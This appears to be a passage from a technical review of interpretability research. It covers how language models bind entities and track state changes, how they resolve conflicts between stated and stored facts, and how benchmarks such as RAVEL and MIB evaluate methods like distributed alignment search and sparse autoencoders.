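According to this fit, doubling a model's size multiplies its capacity by about 1.8. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.674 to 1.251, which corresponds to a factor between 1.6 and 2.4. The estimate uses only 11 models from four families, excluding one whose capacity was beyond the measured range. The researchers found the relationship after seeing the data, so it still needs a planned replication. Current leading models are far outside the range of sizes tested.

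A coarser test on models with up to 12 billion parameters shows how risky it would be to extrapolate. It recorded the smallest tested number of pairs at which recall was below the halfway point:

| Family | Model sizes (billions of parameters) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.41, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 3, 10, 24, 16 |

The test stopped at 24 pairs, so the true figure for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model may be higher. The median was 3 for models trained with pre-2023 methods and 16 for newer ones. The two groups also differ in data, architecture and much else, so the comparison can't show what caused the gap.

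Unrelated text between the list and the question also reduces recall. With eight pairs, median recall across eight models was 54% when the question came straight after the list and 20% when 256 tokens of filler separated them. Part of this loss does not depend on the number of pairs, because the filler also made models worse at recalling a single pair.

An entity's place in the list helped predict which questions a model got wrong, and the overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing. Errors were least common at the start of the list, but they didn't become rarer again at the end, as they had in the experiments with 20 groups. The filler before the question may have removed the advantage of the last entries.

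Recall curves alone can't show whether a model has lost a binding or holds it but fails to retrieve it, since both produce the same wrong answers. In *Legible Failures*, probes recovered the right partner more often than chance from trials the model got wrong, which suggests that retrieval failed in at least some cases.

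## When the text updates or contradicts a fact

In the binding prompts described so far, each person keeps one country and each box keeps its objects. In "The apple is in Box A. Move the apple to Box B", the first sentence is out of date once the model has read the second. A text can also contradict something the model learned in training, for example by stating that the capital of Poland is London. In both cases, a newer value conflicts with an older one.

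Attention only moves information forwards, so the vectors at "The apple is in Box A" can't change when the model reads the next sentence. To keep track of the current state, the model would have to write the boxes' new contents into the vectors of later tokens. It could instead leave the two sentences uncombined until it reads a question.

### The boxes task

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) introduced the standard test of such updates. Each scenario describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, then 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model has to name the contents of every box at the start and after each operation, which gives 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

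Kim and Schuster designed their test in response to shortcuts in an older one. Li and colleagues (2021) trained a probe on two language models, T5 and BART, as the models read about liquids being poured between beakers. The probe recovered about 75% of the beakers' states. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of these beakers were still in their initial state. Another 24.9% were empty after an instruction that gives the answer by itself, such as "Drain the fourth beaker". On the remaining 12.4%, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

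The boxes task has several controls against such shortcuts:

- Any object can be in any box, so a model can't rely on where things usually are.
- No operation simply empties a box.
- The worked examples in the prompt never have the same number of objects in each box as the test scenario, so the model can't reuse an example by changing the names.
- One version uses different objects and wording in the examples and the test, such as "Pick up the furby in Container A" instead of "Move the car from Box 1".
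- Another version includes operations such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3", which don't name the objects.

Kim and Schuster also separately scored questions about boxes whose contents had changed. On these questions, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5 did better than a baseline that guessed among objects mentioned together with the box, and was still right more than 25% of the time after seven changes to the same box. A small T5 model was nearly perfect after fine-tuning on the task. When fine-tuned only on scenarios with at most two operations, it still answered over 45% of questions about longer sequences correctly.

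Only the GPT-3.5 models had been trained on large amounts of code, so Kim and Schuster suggested that code helps models learn to track changes. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested this idea on DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that small models tracked changes much better when the changes were part of natural stories. The early failures therefore seem partly due to the artificial format of the boxes task.

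### Does the model keep a current state?

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether models keep a running record of what each box contains, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, with further tests in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained probes on the vector at the last token of prompts ending in "Box 1 contains the". If this vector held the contents of every box, a probe should be able to tell which box each object is in. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Probes that only had to detect whether an object was in the box named at the end of the prompt were right nearly 90% of the time, with chance at 50%.

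Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it knows which box the question is about. If the model worked through the operations one at a time in successive layers, probes should find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but the probes found no such sequence.

A failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, since the model could store it in a form the probe can't read. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, tested the same question with interventions. In their prompts, Box R contains the rabbit, Box S the sock and Box T the toy. The model is then told to swap the items of Box S and Box R and asked what Box R contains, which is now the sock.

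Patching activations between prompts that differed in one element showed that information about the sock went directly from its first mention to the end of the prompt, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence and the question. This suggests that the model did not rewrite the boxes' contents after the swap, because information about the sock should then have passed through its new box.

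They also compared patches at two points, the full stop after the swap sentence and the colon after "Answer". The patch at the full stop mainly affected the answer about one box. The patch at the colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The model therefore processes some information about the swap before it reaches the question, but doesn't seem to build a complete new state.

### Redirecting the pointer after a swap

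Oh and Demberg call their explanation retrieval-conditioned rebinding. The rabbit and the sock keep their original binding IDs, say 0 and 1. When the question mentions Box R, whose ID is 0, the model uses the swap to replace 0 with 1, then looks up the object with ID 1.

They used path patching to find the attention heads that do this, then replaced the outputs of all other heads with average values. The scores below count an answer as right if it has the highest logit among the candidate objects:

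| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit only | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

In Gemma-2-9B, one group of these heads selects the position to read from. Oh and Demberg copied only this group's attention weights into the original prompt from a second prompt, whose answer was the first object in its list. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original list, by 6.79. When the second prompt's answer was a different object in the same position, copying the weights raised that object's logit by only 0.26. The heads' attention therefore carries a position, like the pointers in a lookback.

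To test whether these heads match binding IDs, they shifted the ID in the query, the keys, or both. If a head compares the two IDs, shifting either one should redirect its attention, and shifting both should leave its attention unchanged. In Gemma-2-9B, the most-attended ID changed in 47% of prompts when they shifted the query, 31% when they shifted the keys, and 12% when they shifted both. A random shift changed it in 6%. The effects in Gemma-3-12B were small. In the Llama models, shifting the keys had a larger effect than shifting the query, and shifting both didn't cancel the effect. So the evidence for matching is clear in only one of the four models, Gemma-2-9B.

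### Adding and removing objects

For an operation such as "Put the watch into Box 1", Tang and colleagues found a circuit similar to the one for static lists. The initial description and the put operation share many of the late heads that retrieve the object. The early heads that bind the object to the box mostly differ, but they do a similar job. The two circuits also pass on the object's position in nearly the same directions of the residual stream.

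The model handles removal differently, by attaching what Tang and colleagues call a remove tag to the object in the instruction. The tag later makes that object a less likely answer. A probe could detect the tag at both the object and the box label, but erasing the information the probe used brought the removed object back as an answer only when they erased it at the object. So the tag that affects the answer marks the object as gone without recording which box it left.

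In the original task, each object is in only one box, so this shortcut gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompts in which it should fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object:

| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
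| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat prompt is ambiguous because the hat isn't in the box it is supposed to be removed from, so the instruction may just name the wrong box. The pill prompt is a fairer test. For both, erasing the tag at the best layer restored the object in 59% to 74% of the failures. When an object had been put back, erasing the tag helped in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, probably because the model also has to account for the order of the operations. Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed on these prompts, so something in the larger model can override the tag.

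Moving an object combines both operations. In "Move the apple to Box B", the apple gets a remove tag and Box B gets a tag showing that the apple is there. The tag on Box B must somehow outweigh the remove tag when the question is about Box B.

The two studies agree that models work out the answer when asked, but they describe different kinds of updates, probably because their tasks differ. Tang and colleagues' operations name the object, so the model can tag it. The swap instruction names only boxes and removes no object, so tagging objects as gone wouldn't help.

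Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects makes it less necessary for models to track the state step by step. The swap experiments suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, since models also didn't work out the result until the question when the instruction named no objects. But a single swap hardly requires a running state. Oh and Demberg found the same pattern with more boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap, but not with long chains of changes. According to Tang and colleagues, small models that Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) fine-tuned to track rearrangements did combine the changes across layers, so transformers can learn to do this.

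### A stated fact against a stored one

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tests Pythia and GPT-2 models on text that contradicts facts stored in their weights. In one example, the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" is followed by a question about Poland's capital. "London" is the answer given in the text, and "Warsaw" is the answer stored in the weights. The paper combines countries with wrong capitals to make 62,992 prompts.

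The more often a country's name appeared in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia, the more often the model gave the capital it had learned in training instead of the city stated in the prompt. Models were also less likely to give the stated city if that city was common in the training data, so they were more likely to repeat Palikir than Beijing. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the learned capital more often, first for common countries and then for rarer ones. These are correlations, and common countries may differ from rare ones in other ways.

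To find the heads that influence the choice, Yu and colleagues used head attribution, which measures how much each head directly favours one answer over the other:

contribution = (u_London − u_Warsaw) · Wz

Here z is the head's output at the last token, W is the matrix that converts it into a residual stream vector, and u_London and u_Warsaw are the vectors the model uses to compute the two words' logits. A positive result favours London and a negative one Warsaw.

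In Pythia-1.4B, they selected one memory head, which favoured the stored answer, and one in-context head, which favoured the stated answer. They then tried multiplying each head's value vectors by a constant. Multiplying the memory head's by −0.7 worked best for producing the stated answer. This reverses the head's effect, so a contribution of −2, favouring the stored answer, would become +1.4, favouring the stated one. Across all prompts, stated answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and stored answers fell from 43% to 4%. The effect of a country's frequency also disappeared.

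This shows that one head can control the choice, but not that the model's memory of capitals depends on it, since the intervention reverses the head's output instead of removing it. Making the model rely on its memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of stored answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention may not be enough, because the MLP layers help store facts.

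The memory head also seems to be specific to geography. Its weights mostly promote geographical words. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many subjects, the model gave both the stored and the stated answers less often.

### Recalling a fact by suppressing a copy

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) used a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small gave the answer stated in the prompt in 96% of 10,000 cases. Two heads in its last two layers accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total support for the stored answer.

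These heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit rather than retrieving "Apple". McDougall and colleagues (2023) had already described one of them as a head that suppresses copying. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention to the stated answer by five, the share of prompts where GPT-2 gave the stored answer rose from 4% to about 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the share from 30% to about 50%.

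The heads might detect that the statement is false, or they might suppress any repeated word. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by making the first sentence true. Strengthening the heads then made the models less accurate. With attention multiplied by ten, both models gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also" instead. The heads therefore suppress copying in general, which helps only when the copied word is wrong.

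Also, 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts didn't require recall because the subject contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the stored answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In Pythia, the intervention raised the share of stored answers from about 30% to 40% when the subject didn't contain the answer. This is better evidence of recall, but the effect is much smaller than the original result suggests.

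The repeated sentence also encourages copying. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" GPT-2 then gave the stored answer in 49.8% of prompts, up from 5.0% in the original format. Using a question had about as much effect as strengthening the two heads, though the two sets of prompts weren't identical.

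### Conflicts in newer models

The results from GPT-2 and Pythia don't carry over well to newer models. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head in Llama 3.1 8B that strongly favoured the stated answer, while support for the stored answer was spread over many heads. Switching off that one head, or strengthening the two that most favoured the stored answer, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to 22%.

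A head's role can also change with the prompt. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia-6.9B that favours the answer in the text when the answer is a place, but the memorized one when it is a language. Its effects nearly cancel out on average, so a search over the whole dataset would miss it. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues (2025) found that heads can switch roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Scaling a single head is therefore an unreliable way to control whether a model answers from memory or from the text.

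How early in the network representations align may also matter. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) compares conflicts in text with conflicts involving images in Qwen, Gemma and Ministral models. Back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one so that the remaining layers can process it further, reduced the number of answers from stored knowledge. In Ministral, it also brought the share of answers based on the prompt closer to the level for text. The paper links the difference between images and text to representations that don't align early enough.

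### Where the two answers meet

Stored and stated answers start at different tokens and compete at the last token. Ortu and colleagues traced this in GPT-2 by converting the residual stream into logits after each layer. In early layers, "Google" was strongest at its own token, and "Apple" was strongest at "iPhone". At the last token, both logits rose through the layers, and "Google", the stated answer, began to pull ahead after the fifth of the 12 layers. *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) also found that the competition in GPT-2 occurs mainly in later layers and depends on a few attention heads.

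It is less certain than this suggests where the stored answer first appears. Dotsinski and colleagues found little sign of the stored answer at the subject in GPT-2 for topics such as arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer. In Pythia and Llama, it was strongest at the end of the phrase stating the relation, such as "was developed by". Causal tracing gives better evidence that recall begins at the subject.

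Patching is harder to use on the competition itself. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies prompts with contradictory examples, points out that an early head may detect a conflict that a later head resolves. Replacing the early head's output with its output from a prompt without a conflict leaves the later head nothing to resolve, so the early head looks as if it resolves conflicts. The paper therefore uses attribution to find the later heads.

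Recall and binding share the residual stream at the last token, where late attention heads add support for both the stored answer and the one in the text. Some heads also affect both processes, since by suppressing a copied word they make the model more likely to output the stored fact. But these experiments don't show that the same heads extract stored facts and retrieve bound objects. In Pythia-1.4B, the memory head and the in-context head that Yu and colleagues selected are in different layers.

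Updates within a text involve more shared components, because the old and new values both come from the prompt and many of the same late heads retrieve them. Removing an object also resembles copy suppression, since both make a word from the prompt less likely as an answer, but it isn't known whether the same heads do both. Tang and colleagues looked for a circuit that removes the object and didn't find one.

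## Testing methods on separating one fact from another

When a model reads "Paris", the vector at that token comes to contain the city's country, continent, language and many other facts. Replacing it with the vector for Tokyo can make the model answer "Japan" when the prompt asks for the country. But this swap also tends to change the model's answers about continent and language, so it doesn't show which part of the vector carries the country.

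*RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests whether interpretation methods can separate one fact about an entity from another. For example, a method has to find a part of the vector that can change the country the model assigns to Paris without changing its language or continent. The entities and attributes come from facts the model learned in training, not from pairs stated in the prompt.

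### Data and scores

The dataset covers five types of entity:

| Entity type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
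| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

To test Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues kept 2,800 entities and the templates that the model handles best. The model answered 94% to 97% of the prompts that remained correctly, depending on the entity type.

The data has two train-test splits. In the Entity split, the training and test sets have different entities but the same templates. In the Context split, they have the same entities but different templates, so memorization is possible. In the Entity split, linear probes at layer 7 gave the right country for 78% of new cities, but the right birth year for only 1% of new laureates. In the Context split, both figures were 100%.

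Each test is an interchange intervention between two entities. If the target attribute is the country, the scores are:

- **Cause:** the share of country prompts for which the answer changes to the other city's country.
- **Isolation:** the share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
- **Disentangle:** the average of Cause and Isolation.

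Suppose an experimenter patches from Tokyo into prompts about Paris:

| Prompt asks for | Replace the whole vector | Change nothing | Replace only the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | France | Japan |
| Continent | Asia | Europe | Europe |
| Language | Japanese | French | French |
| Cause | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Isolation | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disentangle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Replacing everything and changing nothing both score 0.5, so a Disentangle score near 0.5 is no evidence that a method has separated anything.

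### What each method does to the vector

Every method expresses the vectors for Paris and Tokyo in some set of coordinates, copies the coordinates that should encode the country from Tokyo's vector into Paris's, and converts the result back. The function that computes the coordinates is called a featurizer.

- **Principal component analysis (PCA)** rotates the vector so that its coordinates follow the directions of greatest variation. A linear classifier, trained to predict the country from as few coordinates as possible, then selects which ones to copy.
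- **A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** converts the vector h into a longer list of features, f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁), and rebuilds it as W₂f + b₂. Its training penalizes both reconstruction errors and feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. A classifier again selects the features. Any information that the SAE fails to reconstruct is lost in the patch.
- **A relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP)** looks for directions whose removal makes the country hard to predict. One part of the training improves a linear classifier, and the other chooses the directions to remove so that the classifier does as badly as possible. The patch copies the vector's components along those directions.
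- **Differential binary masking (DBM)** leaves the vector's entries, or neurons, as they are and learns which ones to copy. During training, each entry can be a mixture of the Paris and Tokyo values. The training gradually forces every entry to take one value or the other.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** learns the directions themselves, by training on the results of patches.

### Distributed alignment search

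DAS changes the vector h by

h' = h + RᵀR(h_source − h)

Here h_source is the vector from the other prompt, and R is a matrix with k orthonormal rows (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). Multiplying the difference between the two vectors by R gives its components along the k learned directions, and multiplying those by Rᵀ gives a vector with as many entries as h. The new vector matches h_source along the learned directions and h along every direction perpendicular to them.

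For example, let h = (5, 0), h_source = (0, 5) and R = (0.6, 0.8), a single direction. Then R(h_source − h) = −3 + 4 = 1, so h' = (5, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8). The value along R rises from 3 to 4, matching h_source, while the value along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −4. A mask on the two neurons can't make this change. Copying the first entry gives (0, 0), copying the second gives (5, 5), and copying both gives (0, 5), which also changes the perpendicular value.

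The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R to minimize

L_cause = −log p(Japan)

where p(Japan) is the patched model's probability for "Japan" after a country prompt about Paris. The training averages this loss over many pairs of cities. It doesn't penalize side effects, so DAS may learn a subspace that also changes the language and continent.

Huang and colleagues therefore added a second objective. For every other attribute, the patched model should still give the original answer:

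L = L_cause + the average of −log p(original answer) over the other attributes

This version is called multi-task DAS, or MDAS, and extending DBM in the same way gives MDBM. Researchers can choose how to balance the two objectives. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which uses MDAS to change the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, trains on pairs that test the language and pairs that test the other five attributes in a ratio of 5 to 1.

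### Results for Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues patched the residual stream at the entity's last token. The first two columns of scores give Disentangle, in percent, averaged over all five entity types. The last two columns are for cities in the Entity split.

| Method | Entity split | Context split | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
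| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

The whole-vector patch scores below 50%, so it must sometimes produce neither entity's answer. Changing nothing would score about 48%, half the model's accuracy. By that standard, PCA failed, and the SAE and RLAP achieved almost nothing on average.

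MDAS clearly performs best on cities, but its Isolation score is high partly because it changes the answer less often. For a city's country, DAS had a Cause score of 84% and an Isolation score of 30%, while MDAS had 66% and 83%. For a city's language in the Context split, MDAS changed the answer in only 20% of tests. With verbs in the Entity split, it changed the past tense in 1.2% of tests, and its average for verbs (49.5) was lower than that of ordinary DAS (51.8).

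The ranking isn't a fair comparison of featurizers, because the methods learned from different information. PCA and the SAE found their coordinates without labels, and a classifier then selected features that predict the country, which may not be the ones that change the model's answer. DBM and DAS were trained directly on the kind of intervention the benchmark scores, and the multi-task versions were trained on both parts of the score. The SAE's low result could therefore come from poor features or from a poor selection among them.

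The comparison between DBM and DAS is fair because both had the same kind of supervision. In both splits, DAS beat DBM, and MDAS beat MDBM. These results support the view that attributes lie along directions that combine many neurons.

The results also depend on the layer. For the country of a city, MDAS found a feature with a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards, but its Isolation score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Features from early layers didn't generalize to new cities. This fits the finding that early layers gradually enrich the subject's vector.

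The last token may not always be the best place to intervene, so *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to choose the token as well as the directions. *MIB* (2025), a wider benchmark that includes RAVEL's city data, tests interventions at both the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. It found that methods can separate country, continent and language, though less well in Llama 3.

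### Trained masks for every set of features

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, selected features the same way for every featurizer, including SAEs, by training a mask on interventions. A low score could therefore no longer be explained by a classifier choosing features poorly. They used neurons as the baseline and DAS, which learned its directions together with the mask, as the upper reference point.

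The task was to change a city's country but not its continent, or the reverse. GPT-2 small knows few cities well, so each prompt began with five worked examples. Chaudhary and Geiger kept only cities with one-token names whose country and continent the model knew, which left 40. They tested four publicly available SAEs, one from OpenAI, one from Joseph Bloom and two from Apollo. These are the Disentangle scores in percent:

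| Features | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Only the OpenAI SAE roughly matched the neurons, and no SAE came close to DAS. The neuron baseline is itself weak. To change the country at layer 1, the mask copied 89% of the neurons, which preserved the continent in only 46% of tests. Some of those successes probably didn't require separating country from continent, because the 1,600 interventions for each target correspond to all combinations of the 40 cities, and many of those pairs share a continent.

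Some SAEs also lost factual information before any features were swapped. When the Bloom SAE's reconstruction replaced the vector at layer 1, the model kept only about half of its correct answers, compared with 95% for the OpenAI SAE. Low scores for the Bloom SAE therefore don't show that its features mix country with continent.

DAS also has an advantage because it could fit its directions to these particular cities. Chaudhary and Geiger divided the pairs at random, so the same cities could appear in training and test. With 40 cities and 768 entries in each vector, DAS could easily find directions that work for these cities without representing countries in general. The scores above 90% are good evidence that GPT-2 small's vectors for these cities are separable, but weaker evidence about cities outside the set.

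### Current autoencoders

SAEs have improved since 2024, and so has the way researchers select their features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made RAVEL one of eight tests they ran on more than 200 SAEs. Like Chaudhary and Geiger, they trained a mask to choose the features, optimizing it for both Cause and Isolation. Their version covers three attributes of cities (country, continent and language) and three of Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). A combination of MDAS and a trained mask scored 0.87, which they use as the upper reference point.

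Researchers normally use SAEs with 20 to 200 active features per token, because people find those features easier to interpret. In that range, the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries of features nested inside larger ones, scored best on RAVEL. But RAVEL scores generally rose with the number of active features, and were highest above 400 per token. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few features can be active, each has to combine several concepts.

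Later studies used the same test on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated an SAE from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tested SAEs trained on rescaled activations, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the amount of training data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal SAEs with versions in which part of the network stayed random.

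| Features in Gemma-2-2B | Disentangle | Source |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS with a trained mask | 0.87 | Karvonen and colleagues |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.72–0.74 | Korznikov and colleagues |
| SAE on rescaled activations | 0.717 | *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* |
| Gemma Scope SAE, 65,000 features | 0.706 | Chanin |
| ReLU SAE, 500 million training tokens | 0.641 | *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* |
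| BatchTopK SAE, features kept near random directions | up to 0.78 | Korznikov and colleagues |
| BatchTopK SAE, features fixed to random directions | 0.57–0.62 | Korznikov and colleagues |

Most of the normally trained SAEs score a little over halfway between 0.5, the approximate score for changing nothing, and the reference score of 0.87. They do much better than the SAE in the original RAVEL paper, but the model, attributes and selection method have all changed, so the difference doesn't measure progress in SAEs alone.

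More training data hardly helps. The ReLU SAE scored 0.657 after 5 million tokens, slightly higher than after 500 million. Fixing known flaws in the features may not help either. *C²R* (2026) reduces feature splitting, in which several features share one concept, and feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. Its RAVEL score was about the same as that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, perhaps because a mask can select all the features that share a concept together.

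The random versions show that a good score doesn't guarantee meaningful features. A trained mask can find a useful combination among tens of thousands of features even when their directions are random. But the fully random directions scored at least 0.1 lower than the trained ones, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that RAVEL can't distinguish learned features from random ones. The version that beat normal training was only partly random, since each direction could learn a good deal while keeping a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point.

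Small differences between SAEs are also easy to misread. When Chanin repeated the test five times on one SAE, the standard deviation was 0.001 for Disentangle but 0.019 for Cause. Isolation must have moved in the opposite direction to Cause, so training the mask seems to produce a different balance between the two each time. With a single run per SAE, a difference between two SAEs would have to be about 0.075 on Cause to be reliable, compared with 0.004 on Disentangle.

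### Facts that depend on one another

A perfect RAVEL score requires a model to answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that its people speak French and that it is in Europe. But a city's country determines its continent and largely predicts its language, so a model might infer both from the country instead of storing each fact separately. If so, changing the country should change the other answers too, and RAVEL would count this correct behaviour as a failure of isolation.

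In the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same kind of effect counts as a success, because swapping the state was supposed to change the capital too. Whether a change in a second fact is a side effect or a consequence depends on how the model computes that fact.

Huang and colleagues chose attributes that depend on each other to different degrees. They found that some pairs, such as country and language, were hard to separate with every supervised method they tried, while language and continent could be separated. Since the methods have different training objectives, the shared difficulty suggests that part of the entanglement is in the model.

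Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, although knowing one reveals little about the other, so correlation in the world doesn't explain every case. Their answers are both numbers in a similar range, which may lead the model to represent them in similar ways. Time zones are a simpler case. Many of the answers begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a patch that changes the continent can also change the start of the time zone.

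Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a feature with perfect Cause and Isolation scores may not exist. A high score shows that a model's representations of two facts can be separated, at least for the entities tested, but a low score could mean either that the method missed the right feature or that the model has no such feature. The benchmark can still rank methods on the same model, since all the methods face the same limit, but a method's distance from a perfect score doesn't measure how much it has missed.

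## Testing methods on circuits and binding variables

RAVEL covers only stored facts. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark released in 2025, also includes tasks whose answers come from the prompt. It has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method must find the components and connections a model uses for a task. In the variable track, a method must find where the activations encode the result of one step of the task, such as the position of the right answer in a list.

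Researchers often test new methods on models and prompts of their own choosing, so their results are hard to compare. MIB therefore fixes the tasks and models. It also pairs each prompt with a counterfactual prompt, because the choice of counterfactual affects which components patching can find.

Researchers can run quick checks on a public test set, but the leaderboard uses a private one. Researchers upload a circuit or a featurizer, and the organizers score it on the private prompts, so nobody can adjust a method to fit those prompts. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, add that the private prompts for one task contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

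The models in MIB are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small by 2026 standards. MIB tests a model on a task only if the model's accuracy on that task is at least 75%.

### How the four tasks relate to recall and binding

| Task | Example | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | Names from the prompt |
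| Multiple choice (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with the options A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. brown (D) | A colour and a letter from the prompt |
| ARC | A school science question with four options | A stored fact, and a letter from the prompt |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" (38) | A calculation |

Multiple choice is the closest of the four tasks to entity binding, because the model has to find the letter that belongs to "brown". ARC requires the same step, but the model must first work out the right option from its stored knowledge. The indirect-object task involves less binding, because the model can answer by finding the name that appears only once and doesn't have to pair Mary with an attribute. The arithmetic task tests neither binding nor recall of a fact about an entity.

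None of the four tasks tests recall directly. The variable track adds one that does, RAVEL's city prompts. The circuit track had no such task in 2025, and it still had the same twelve combinations of model and task when *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) used it in October 2026. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well methods find the circuits for stored facts.

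### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the indirect-object task and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the circuit has 26 attention heads. In the example about the apple, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", early heads detect that the name has appeared before.
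2. Other heads carry this information to the last token, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. These later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit's backup heads, which take over when researchers disable the name movers, make it hard to rank heads by patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the logit difference fell when they patched each group with values from a counterfactual prompt. The effect was 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups, which would make the backups look more important.

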